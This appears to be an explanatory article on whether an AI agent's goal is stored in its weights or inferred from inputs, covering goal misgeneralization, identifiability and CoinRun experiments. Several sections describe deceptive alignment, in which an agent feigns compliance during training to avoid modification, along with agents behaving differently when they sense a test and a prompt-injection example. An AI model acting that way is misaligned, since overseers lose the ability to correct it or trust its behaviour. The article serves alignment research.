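# Telling whether an agent's goal is stored in its weights or inferred from its inputs

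## What it means for a goal to be stored or inferred

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot controller, or a language model that operates a web browser. Programmers usually create a modern agent by setting up a training process that scores the agent's behaviour and adjusts the agent until the scores are high, rather than by writing down how it should choose. The trained agent often behaves as though it had a goal. For example, it may head for the exit of a maze or keep editing a piece of software until the tests pass.

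A *stored goal* is one that training has fixed inside the agent, so the agent pursues the same thing whatever anyone tells or shows it. Researchers usually say that the agent has "internalized" such a goal. An *inferred goal* is one that the agent takes from what it observes while it runs, such as an instruction, a reward signal or a partner's behaviour. An agent with a stored goal and one with an inferred goal can take the same actions throughout training and then act differently once the observations change.

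### A grid world with a sign

In a simple example, an agent starts in the centre of a five-by-five grid and moves one tile at a time. The corner tiles are red, blue, green and yellow, and the others are grey. A sign beside the grid shows a patch of colour. The designers want the agent to walk to the corner that matches the sign, and this is the *intended objective*. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent steps on a corner tile or has used up twenty moves.

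At every step the agent receives *inputs*, also called its context. Here they can be written as eighty numbers: three for the colour of each tile, two for the agent's position and three for the colour on the sign. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns these inputs into actions, often written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a on receiving input s. In modern agents, a neural network computes the policy by multiplying and adding. A toy network that passes the eighty inputs through 32 intermediate values to four outputs, one per direction, has 2,688 *weights*, the multipliers on its connections. The 32 intermediate values are its *activations*, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. Activations can carry a lot of information about the agent's current situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*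 (2026) recovered a map of a grid world from the activations of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, before the model had begun to reason about its move.

*Reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action, here 1 for reaching the matching tile and 0 for anything else. Training looks for weights that make the expected total as large as possible, usually with a discount for delay. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the direct four-move route is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and an eight-move detour about 0.43, so training favours the direct route. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two computations involved. A forward pass runs the network to choose an action, and a backward pass works out how to change the weights. When training ends the backward passes stop. (Some newer methods go on updating weights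 during use, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) weighs them against methods that only add to the context. The stored/inferred distinction is cleanest where the weights are frozen.)

Reward acts on the weights, and the network never receives it as an input unless the designers choose to feed it in. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective once training is over. The designers of the grid world could delete the reward function and the agent would still walk to its tile.

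Which tile the agent walks to depends on the *training distribution*, the situations that appear in training and how often each appears. Suppose the designers shuffle the four colours among the corners before every episode but mistakenly leave the sign showing red throughout. The goal "go to the top-left corner" then earns a reward only a quarter of the time, so training eliminates it. "Go to the red tile" and "go to the tile that the sign names" both earn a reward every time, so the rewards don't favour one over the other.

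"Go to the red tile" is here a *proxy goal*, one that coincides with the intended objective in training but can differ from it elsewhere. If the sign later shows blue and the agent still goes straight to red, that is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, contrast it with capability misgeneralization, where the agent becomes incompetent and, in this grid, would bump along a wall until its moves ran out. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how a proxy can differ from the intended goal with a maze in which every training door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects.

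Definitions of "goal" vary in strictness. Hubinger and colleagues confine their analysis to networks that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without any such search, and a network with 32 activations may contain only reflexes. Ngo and colleagues set a somewhat weaker condition. The policy must consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it leads to certain favoured outcomes, but it may represent those outcomes only implicitly in its weights and activations. A still weaker sense is enough to ask whether a goal is stored or inferred. In this sense, a goal is the outcome towards which an agent's behaviour steers across a range of situations, whether or not the agent plans.

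### Two channels, three outcomes

Hubinger and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Paul Christiano, describe two ways information about the training objective can get into an agent. It can arrive through parameter updates, as training shapes the weights, or through the input channel, when the agent observes something that reveals what training rewards. In the grid world, thousands of small weight changes may give the agent a tendency to move towards red, or the agent may read the sign.

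From these channels they derive three ways an agent could end up doing well on the training objective after long and varied training. One is internalization, in which the updates adjust the agent's objective until it matches the training objective. The agent's objective is then stored in its weights, and further evidence about what the designers want doesn't change it.

Alternatively, the agent may build a model of the training objective as part of its general knowledge of the world, and training may then alter the agent's own objective so that it "points to" that model. Such an agent pursues the training objective as it currently understands it, so what it pursues changes as its understanding improves. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment.

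In the remaining case, *deceptive alignment*, the agent also has a model of the training objective but uses it only as a means to a different goal of its own. It satisfies the training objective because training would otherwise modify it. The paper's example is a three-by-three grid in which training rewards reaching corner A, while the agent's objective is for corner B to be reached as often as possible. There are five episodes, and the weights can be updated only after the first two. If the agent goes to B immediately, training changes it to seek A, and B is reached only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three.

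The example relies on the strong assumption that the agent knows all of this. The toy network above meets none of the three conditions the paper lists for deceptive alignment: an objective that extends across parameter updates, some model of the objective that training is selecting for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually go away.

In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger borrowed an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, about three people who follow the Bible for different reasons but all behave impeccably while God is watching. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he is devoted to finding out what it asks and doing it. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but follows it to stay out of hell.

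Pascal shows why "stored or inferred" is a different question from "aligned or misaligned". The deceptive agent has a stored goal, corner B, and an inferred goal, corner A, which it pursues as a means to the stored one. We therefore have to settle separately where a goal's content came from and why the agent pursues it. Stored goals aren't necessarily safe either, since the agent that goes to red under a blue sign has a stored goal that is wrong.

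According to a footnote in the paper, training can put information about the objective into the weights without making it part of the agent's goal, for instance as a prior expectation about which tasks are likely. For example, an agent that follows the sign may have seen red signs in nine out of ten training episodes. If an experimenter covers the sign, the agent may well go to red because red is the best guess. The experimenter could mistake this for a stored goal, even though the agent would go to blue if a blue sign were uncovered.

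Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favor storing a goal or inferring it. Storing a goal saves computation while the agent runs. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Inferring the goal from the environment saves space because the agent need not store a full specification, but this works only if the environment contains the information. Early humans could observe nothing that told them about DNA, so they could not have evolved a pointer to genetic fitness. These theoretical arguments favor opposite outcomes, and the paper does not test them with experiments.

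### The rule behind an inferred goal

An inferred goal still depends partly on the weights, because something in them has to turn the input into a goal. In the sign-following agent, this is a stored rule, "go to whatever tile the sign names". Hubinger's talk gives the example of a duckling, which hatches without a built-in picture of its mother but with an innate rule amounting to "the first thing you see is your mother". It then identifies its mother by sight.

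Even a stored goal depends partly on the input. The agent that always seeks red still has to look at the grid to find red. It is therefore more useful to ask which part of the goal stays fixed and which part varies with the input, and the answer depends on which signal is considered. Let c be the signal, here the colour on the sign, and let g = f(c) be the kind of tile the agent seeks, where the weights determine the function f. The goal is stored with respect to c if f returns the same g for every c, and inferred from c if g changes when c does. A goal can be stored with respect to the sign and inferred from something else, such as which corner gave a reward in the previous episode.

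An intermediate case is easy to confuse with a fully inferred goal. Suppose the designers correct their oversight and let the sign show all four colours. Always going to red now succeeds only a quarter of the time, so training pushes the agent to use the sign. The agent might learn one general rule about matching colours, or it might equally learn four separate goals and use the sign to choose between them. Both kinds of agent behave the same way on the four training colours. They differ only when the sign shows a new colour, for example if a purple tile replaces the yellow one and the sign shows purple.

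| Case | Fixed in the weights | Taken from the input | Sign changes from red to blue | Sign shows purple, new to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | "Go to the red tile" | Where the red tile is | Goes to red | Goes to red |
| Goal named by the input | "Go to the tile that matches the sign" | The colour to seek, and where it is | Goes to blue | Goes to purple |
| Stored goals selected by the input | Four goals and a switch | Which of the four applies, and where its tile is | Goes to blue | Goes to the nearest familiar colour, or fails |

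Each row has counterparts in practice. The fixed goal corresponds to the classic workflow in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on reward, where developers train an agent on one task and deploy it on that task. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent's skills become obsolete when the task changes, and developers typically have to train a new agent.

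Moeini and colleagues observe that a single policy that must handle several tasks needs extra input to tell them apart. That input can name the task outright, as the sign does, or provide evidence from which the agent can infer it. Suppose the sign is gone, but the agent plays several episodes in a row on the same grid and its inputs include its past moves and rewards. A suitably trained agent will try the corners, find the one that gives a reward and keep going back, while its weights stay frozen. This is *in-context learning*, solving a task with information in the current input, as opposed to *in-weights learning*, which relies on what training has stored in the weights.

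Early agents that appeared to learn in context did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. Moeini and colleagues also report a hypothesis that would explain this: the network identified the most similar training task and acted as if it were facing that one. If so, these agents belong in the bottom row of the table.

The stored rule can be wrong even when the agent infers its goal exactly as the rule prescribes. For example, a duckling hatched by a farmer follows the farmer. In the talk, Hubinger lists things a pointer might point to, including what a particular computer encodes, what the person in a certain chair says and what the head of the company says. As long as these agree in training, the agent gets the same reward whichever one it follows. Similarly, the grid agent might follow the sign, or whatever patch of colour appears to the left of the grid, where the sign has always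 stood.

### What the answer predicts

The distinction matters in practice for language-model assistants, because their developers mostly want them to infer their goals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, allows the assistant only goals that follow from the specification and applicable instructions, and rules out others such as self-preservation or generating revenue for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that even benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Under this design, the model stores a rule for ranking instructions and a few prohibitions that no prompt can lift, and the conversation supplies the instructions from which it infers its goals.

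Whether training produces what the design describes is an empirical question. Ngo and colleagues cite an encouraging case. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French, which suggests it had learned something general about obeying instructions. But one reason OpenAI gives for its models falling short of the specification is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

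Knowing whether an assistant's goal is stored or inferred would let developers predict its behaviour. If the goal is stored, rewriting the prompt will not redirect it, and correcting a wrong goal means further training. If the goal is inferred from the prompt, a new prompt can change it, including one written by an attacker. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a web article on productivity that ends with a line asking the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The defence has to be a stored rule for deciding whose words count as instructions.

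The same reasoning applies to other signals. An agent that takes its goal from a reward it can observe should change its behavior when someone alters that reward, and a language model that acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards should change its behavior when those beliefs change. If the overseer is replaced, an agent whose rule is to serve "whoever is in charge" will serve the new overseer, while one whose rule is to serve a particular person will not. A deceptively aligned agent will serve the new overseer as long as it expects that the overseer could have it retrained.

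## What theory says behaviour can reveal

While the sign in the grid world stays red, an agent that seeks red and an agent that follows the sign take the same steps and collect the same reward, so watching them for longer would not tell them apart. Researchers call this a failure of *identification*. *Position* (2026), which argues for testing how agents behave as well as whether they succeed, defines a score M as failing to identify a property φ if two policies have equal scores, M(π_A) = M(π_B), but differ in the property, φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B). In the grid world, M is the training reward and φ is whether the goal is stored with respect to the sign. An experimenter therefore needs another measurement of behaviour that differs whenever φ differs.

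### Goals that fit the same behaviour

This is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of unidentifiability.

The *representational* kind arises because one set of preferences has many numerical descriptions. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In general, a reward function R and its rescaled version αR + c, with α positive, have the same optimal policies in every environment. Amin and Singh also put the constant reward function under this heading, which makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Experiments cannot remove this ambiguity, but it does little harm, because rescaling a reward never changes which behaviour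 is optimal.

*Experimental* unidentifiability is more serious. It arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, but less. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, then it values y, and the experimenter can use the distances to estimate how much. The red-seeking and sign-following agents present the same problem, and the experimenter can tell them apart by changing the sign.

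Each observed policy rules out some reward functions, and the true one must be consistent with the policies from all the experiments. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set any rules for moving between states needs few experiments. Each of the first experiments offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once, which halves the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the two options are about equally attractive. With 100 states and a tolerance of one hundredth of the reward range, this takes about 21 experiments. A single environment can be far less informative. In simulations on ten-by-ten mazes with rewards from 0 to 10, even the best estimate from a single maze was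 wrong by more than 5 at its least accurate square.

More data from the same environment would not close that gap. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in one fixed environment identifies the reward only up to a "potential", which is a wider ambiguity than rescaling. A potential assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s, and adds Φ(s) − βΦ(s′) to the reward for a step from s to s′, where β is the discount factor. Along any route, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the agent ranks routes the same way. Observing behaviour in different environments does help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer to new ones, even if it isn't completely identified.

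Amin and Singh's method assumes that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward function in every experiment. An agent that infers its goal from a sign can appear to break the second assumption. If an experimenter moves the walls and changes the sign's colour at the same time, no single reward function over positions will explain the agent's behaviour. The experimenter has to include the sign's colour in the state. "Go to the matching tile" is then one reward function over pairs of position and colour, but only experiments that vary the colour can reveal it.

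*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that the designers of a trained agent know the reward but not what the agent has learned from it. Situations in which the agent's goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour may arise only after training. Training data can also distinguish two goals when the behaviour of the trained agents does not. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, in an environment where nothing else can turn it on. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit both press as often as they can, but the training data show that the reward is for the lamp, because it arrives only after the delay.

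### Three goals and a marker

A calculation shows how much a well-chosen test can add to what an observer knows about an agent's goal. Suppose an agent has learned to run through a video-game level to a coin at the right-hand end, and a marker, such as a floating arrow, always points to the coin. The observer considers three hypotheses: the agent is heading for the right end, for the coin, or for wherever the marker points. The first two goals are stored with respect to the marker, and the third is inferred from it. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/3. The observer assumes that, under each hypothesis, an observed trip has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis predicts it and 0.1 if it doesn't.

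On training levels, all three hypotheses predict the same trip. Each level therefore multiplies the likelihood of each hypothesis by 0.9, so after a thousand levels each still has probability 1/3.

Now the observer moves the coin to the middle of the level, and the marker moves with it. The agent goes to the coin on all three trips. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observations under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of the observations is 0.1³ = 0.001 under the right-end hypothesis and 0.9³ = 0.729 under each of the other two. The right-end hypothesis is nearly ruled out, and the coin and marker hypotheses each have a probability of about 0.50. More trips with the coin and marker together would leave those two probabilities equal.

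Finally, the observer moves the marker off the coin and away from the right end. If the agent goes to the marker three times, the odds in favour of the marker rise by a factor of 729.

| After | Right end | Coin | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of training levels | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Three trips to a moved coin, with the marker on it | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Three more trips, to a marker moved off the coin | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

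The result doesn't depend much on starting with equal probabilities. An observer who initially gave the marker a 1% chance and the coin 99% would put the marker at 0.88 after the same three trips and 0.985 after a fourth. The result depends more on which hypotheses the observer considers. An agent that follows the marker when it sees one and otherwise goes for the coin would also produce every row of the table. To detect that fallback, the observer would have to remove the marker.

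The calculation also depends on an assumption about what the agent believes. An agent that wants the coin would also go to the marker if it had learned that the marker is the more reliable guide to the coin. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses this problem for language models. Researchers can usually guess an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and work out its beliefs from what it does. They are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

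### Agents and devices

All three hypotheses assume the agent has some goal. It might instead be following a set of reflexes, such as "keep moving right and jump at obstacles". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to compare the two kinds of explanation. The paper calls a system a *device* when describing it directly by its responses to inputs, and an *agent* when describing it by a goal it pursues more or less efficiently.

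The method builds one weighted average, or *mixture*, over many possible devices and another over many possible agents. Let M_d be the probability that the device mixture gives to the observed actions, and M_g the probability that the agent mixture gives to them. With equal prior odds,

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

In the test domain, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four moves, so there are 4²⁴ (more than 10¹⁴) possible deterministic devices. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons, and it takes a best step towards that balloon except for occasional errors. The mixtures average over the error rates as well.

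If the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line across empty floor towards one balloon, and each step is the only best move, averaging over error rates gives these steps a probability of 1/11 for an agent seeking that balloon. The balloon has a prior weight of 1/4, so M_g is about 0.023. For the device mixture, the ten steps are ten repetitions of one response, and the formula gives about 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.87. This evidence is modest because a reflex also explains a straight line fairly well. Longer routes with turns are harder to explain by reflexes. In one of the paper's trajectories, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the method still classified it as an agent. It classified running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of devices.

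In one of the trajectories, which bears directly on inferred goals, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. Orseau and colleagues report negative log-probabilities, where a lower number means a better explanation. The device mixture scored 64.5 and the mixture of agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, so an observer who allowed only fixed goals would have concluded that the triangle was a device. When the agent mixture also allowed occasional changes of goal, its score fell to 30.3. An agent that follows a sign could mislead an observer in the same way if the sign changed halfway through. Even with the more flexible mixture, the observer could tell only that the goal changed, not whether a signal changed it.

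Langosco and colleagues use the formalism to define goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment and the agent mixture explains its behaviour better than the device mixture. They checked the definition on scripted trajectories in a twenty-by-twenty grid.

| Scripted behaviour | Agent mixture (negative log-probability) | Device mixture (negative log-probability) | Probability of being an agent |
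|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal at its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method identifies the policy that has become incompetent, but it gives the same 0.9999 to the policy that returns to the old position and the one that follows the goal, although the first has a fixed target and the second takes its target from the input. Telling these two apart requires looking at the probabilities of the individual goals within the agent mixture. Langosco and colleagues included the candidates needed for this, with every accessible square as a fixed goal and one variable goal that moves with the true one. These candidates make different predictions on trials where the goal moves,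 just as the coin and the marker do once they are apart.

The approach is hard to extend beyond such grids because, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, the computation soon becomes intractable and a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest a method that needs less computation. They compare the probability of getting a policy by optimizing a random reward function with the probability of drawing it at random from all policies, and train a classifier to estimate the ratio. This method too measures how goal-directed a policy is, not where its goal came from.

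Whether a system has a goal may also depend on who is judging it. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a reflex ("if it is too cold, heat") and as a goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"), and Orseau and colleagues accept that the choice between such descriptions depends on the observer's prior knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure. That seems right for labels such as "agent". It matters less for whether a goal is stored or inferred, because observers with different priors can agree on the fact of whether the triangle turns round when the marker moves.

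### Intention and guaranteed outcomes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of interventions. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been certain to cause the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed regardless.

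The full definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂. Let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

where U is the agent's utility and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The requirement of a smallest set keeps side effects such as Alice's car out. A further refinement fixes the outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent meant to bring them about.

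Nobody can directly read an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that maximizes expected utility under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. The farther a real system is from that ideal, the less the test reveals about its reasons. For example, a thermostat would pass the test for intending a warm room, because it stops heating when something else keeps the room warm.

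In the marker example, the observer could give the agent the coin at the start of the level and leave the marker elsewhere. A coin-seeker would have no reason to go anywhere, while a marker-follower would still head for the marker. Ward and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents trained on the game CoinRun, and judge that an agent that runs past a coin directly in front of it never intended to get the coin.

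They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana" once, and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. When the user's opening message already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice and gave no hints, but it still gave hints when the message mentioned an apple. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but did not intend to make the user say "apple".

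The agent inferred this goal from the instruction. But a model with a stored goal of hearing the word "banana" would have passed the same test. Guaranteeing an outcome shows what goal an agent has, but not where the goal came from. To learn that, the experimenter must also change the signal, in this case by replacing "banana" in the instruction with another word.

Another of their trials shows how an intervention can give a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text was about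 until the added sentence named it, or that the sentence may have shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and being harmless. The second possibility is a risk in any experiment on inferred goals, because the model may infer a new goal from the sentence that guarantees the outcome. A sensible control is to add a sentence that also names the explosive without guaranteeing any outcome.

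An agent's inputs can include signs that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a policy responds to such signs, the results of a finite set of behavioural tests can fit several hypotheses about what produces the behaviour. For example, an agent might follow the marker only on levels that look like experiments. The observer's three trips would then accurately show what the agent does when tested, but would be a poor guide to what it does on other levels.

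### Which kind of goal training favours

Even if behaviour in training cannot separate the hypotheses, knowledge of the training process might justify giving them unequal priors. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made several such arguments in 2019, and called their analysis speculative.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument from *description length* favours inferring the goal, since a rule for finding it may be shorter than the goal itself. If a full specification takes 1,000 bits, a rule for finding it in the inputs takes 300, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, as in one of the priors that Orseau and colleagues consider, then the rule is 2⁷⁰⁰ times more probable. In the grid world with the permanently red sign, the same argument favours storing the goal, because naming one of four colours takes two bits and a rule for locating and reading a sign surely takes more. The argument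 therefore favours inferring when objectives are long to state and easy to read off from the inputs. Hubinger and colleagues also expect that some wrong goals will usually be simpler than the right one, so a preference for short descriptions may also lead to a stored proxy.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure to save computation time favours storing the goal, because inferring it takes time on every run. A network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic on every forward pass, whether or not it infers the goal from its inputs, so inferring the goal is a disadvantage only if it takes up capacity that the network needs for something else. The effect is more direct for a model that reasons at length before acting. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how large the effect is, and on a complex task the extra time could be small compared with the time the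 task itself takes. Pressure to save time also has a drawback for designers who want a stored goal, because it favours proxies that are quick to compute as well as faithful copies of the objective.

The argument from *speed of learning* is that an agent may come to model the training objective before weight updates have moved its own goal to match. If it also meets the conditions for deceptive alignment, it will then behave as training requires, leaving little pressure on its actual goal, which "crystallizes", in the paper's term. An agent that pursues whatever the objective turns out to be also needs a model of the objective first, because its goal refers to that model. Hubinger and colleagues therefore worry that an agent with such a model will tend to become deceptive before training can change its goal.

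Whether training leads an agent to model the objective from its inputs or store it in its weights depends on how quickly the agent improves its estimate of the objective and how far each mistake in training moves its goal. Ordinary gradient descent makes small changes after each mistake, which favours modelling. But an agent without memory can keep what it learns about the objective only if training writes it into the weights, so its estimate and its goal both change at the pace of the weight updates. The argument is strongest for agents that remember earlier episodes, which Hubinger and colleagues described as hypothetical in 2019. The in-context learners that Moeini and colleagues survey do carry past episodes in their inputs, but their memory would also have to survive weight updates to give modelling this advantage. Language models have a different head start, because they learn a great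 deal from text about what people want before any reward training begins.

None of these arguments is quantitative, so they cannot be combined into a prior of, say, 0.8 that an agent's goal is inferred. They are useful for choosing what to vary in an experiment. If they are right, agents should be more likely to infer their goals when objectives are longer and more readable, and less likely when computation is more tightly limited.

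### Pointing to a goal and containing one

All of this assumes a difference between an agent that contains an objective and one that merely "points to" its model of the objective. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's follow-up post *More variations on pseudo-alignment* found the phrase too vague to mark a difference. The commenter imagined a model of 10 billion bits in which flipping a particular 100 bits would make it pursue a very different objective just as capably, and asked whether such a model could result from internalizing the objective or must have a pointer.

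The 100 bits might be a compact statement of the goal, so that flipping them writes a new one, or they might equally be an address, so that flipping them directs the model to some other part of its knowledge. Both possibilities are consistent with the small number of bits and with the goal changing when the weights change.

Changing the inputs reveals more. A reply under the online version of the 2019 paper describes a corrigibly aligned agent as one whose objective would become the training objective if it fully knew that objective. This implies a prediction that can be tested as in the grid world, where the experimenter keeps the weights fixed, varies the signal c and checks whether the goal g = f(c) changes with it. The test replaces the vague question about pointing with a specific one about c. The answer can be a matter of degree, since an agent may respond to some values of c and ignore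 others.

This answers much of the objection but leaves two cases open. In one, a deceptive agent also changes its behaviour when it learns something new about the training objective. The definition given by Ward and colleagues helps here. In the three-by-three grid with corners A and B, the deceptive agent goes to A to avoid modification. If the experimenter could guarantee that no modification would follow, the agent would go to B from the first episode, but only if it believed the guarantee. An agent that cared about the training objective for its own sake would keep going to A.

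In the other case, the goal points to something that is also stored in the weights. An agent might pursue "whatever the designers want" while relying on a fixed belief, acquired in training, about what that is. If no sign or instruction can shift this belief, the agent will behave exactly like one with a stored goal on every input. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to change the belief, for example by training the agent further on documents that contradict it, and then show that this training had not changed the goal directly.

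## Moving the target in CoinRun and mazes

The coin example in the previous section simplifies a real experiment. In a study released in 2021 and published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in small video games in which the rewarded object always had the same position or appearance. They then changed the position or appearance and recorded where the agents went. Several groups have since repeated or extended the study.

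The games come from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates each level. An agent typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Because the layouts kept changing, it had to learn to navigate unfamiliar levels rather than memorize a few sequences of moves. That skill carries over to the test levels, so an experimenter can tell a wrong goal from incompetence. The agent's only input is the current image on the screen. It has no memory of earlier images and doesn't receive the reward as an input.

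### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, must get past monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. During testing, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random accessible place. The agent generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level.

The number of coins collected is a misleading measure of whether an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent that just runs right will hit many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline implies, so seeing the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

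In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaged over ten training runs, and did not find this influence. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. On this evidence, "ignores the coin" is a good approximation for agents trained in the standard way, though it may not be exactly true of all of them.

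An agent can get the coin by accident very often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A scripted policy that only moved right, right and up, or right and down got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The gap is probably not due to chance, since sampling error with that many levels is about 0.2 percentage points, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. The invisible coin is a cleaner control than the script because the same agent, with the same skills, plays in both conditions and only the coin's visibility changes.

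Single episodes can be more informative than these averages. In most levels the coin lies somewhere on the way to the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves until the agent is about to pass the coin. Once the coin is behind the agent, the two goals require opposite moves. Armstrong and colleagues show the standard agent in this situation, jumping up and down against the right wall indefinitely while the coin is in view to its left. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a study of when agents should ask for help, uses the same modified levels and shows an agent jumping over a coin in the middle and carrying on.

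Armstrong and colleagues' second agent shows that many of the coins the first agent missed were within reach, though some may not have been. They used ACE, their own proprietary algorithm, which compared pictures from training with unlabelled pictures from 50 new levels and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could pick the correct one by looking at two pictures, which supplies a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates. Other researchers can't easily check how ACE arrived at the candidates because it is proprietary, but the result still illustrates how little was missing from the original training data, which fitted both goals equally well.

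### Moving right or moving to the wall

Another proxy besides "go right" fits too. In training the coin stood beside a tall wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by examining two parts of the agent separately.

They had trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an *actor-critic* method. Two small networks share the layers that process the picture. The actor outputs the action, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. Training makes an action more likely when the outcome is better than the critic estimated. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic.

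The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also computed which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward.

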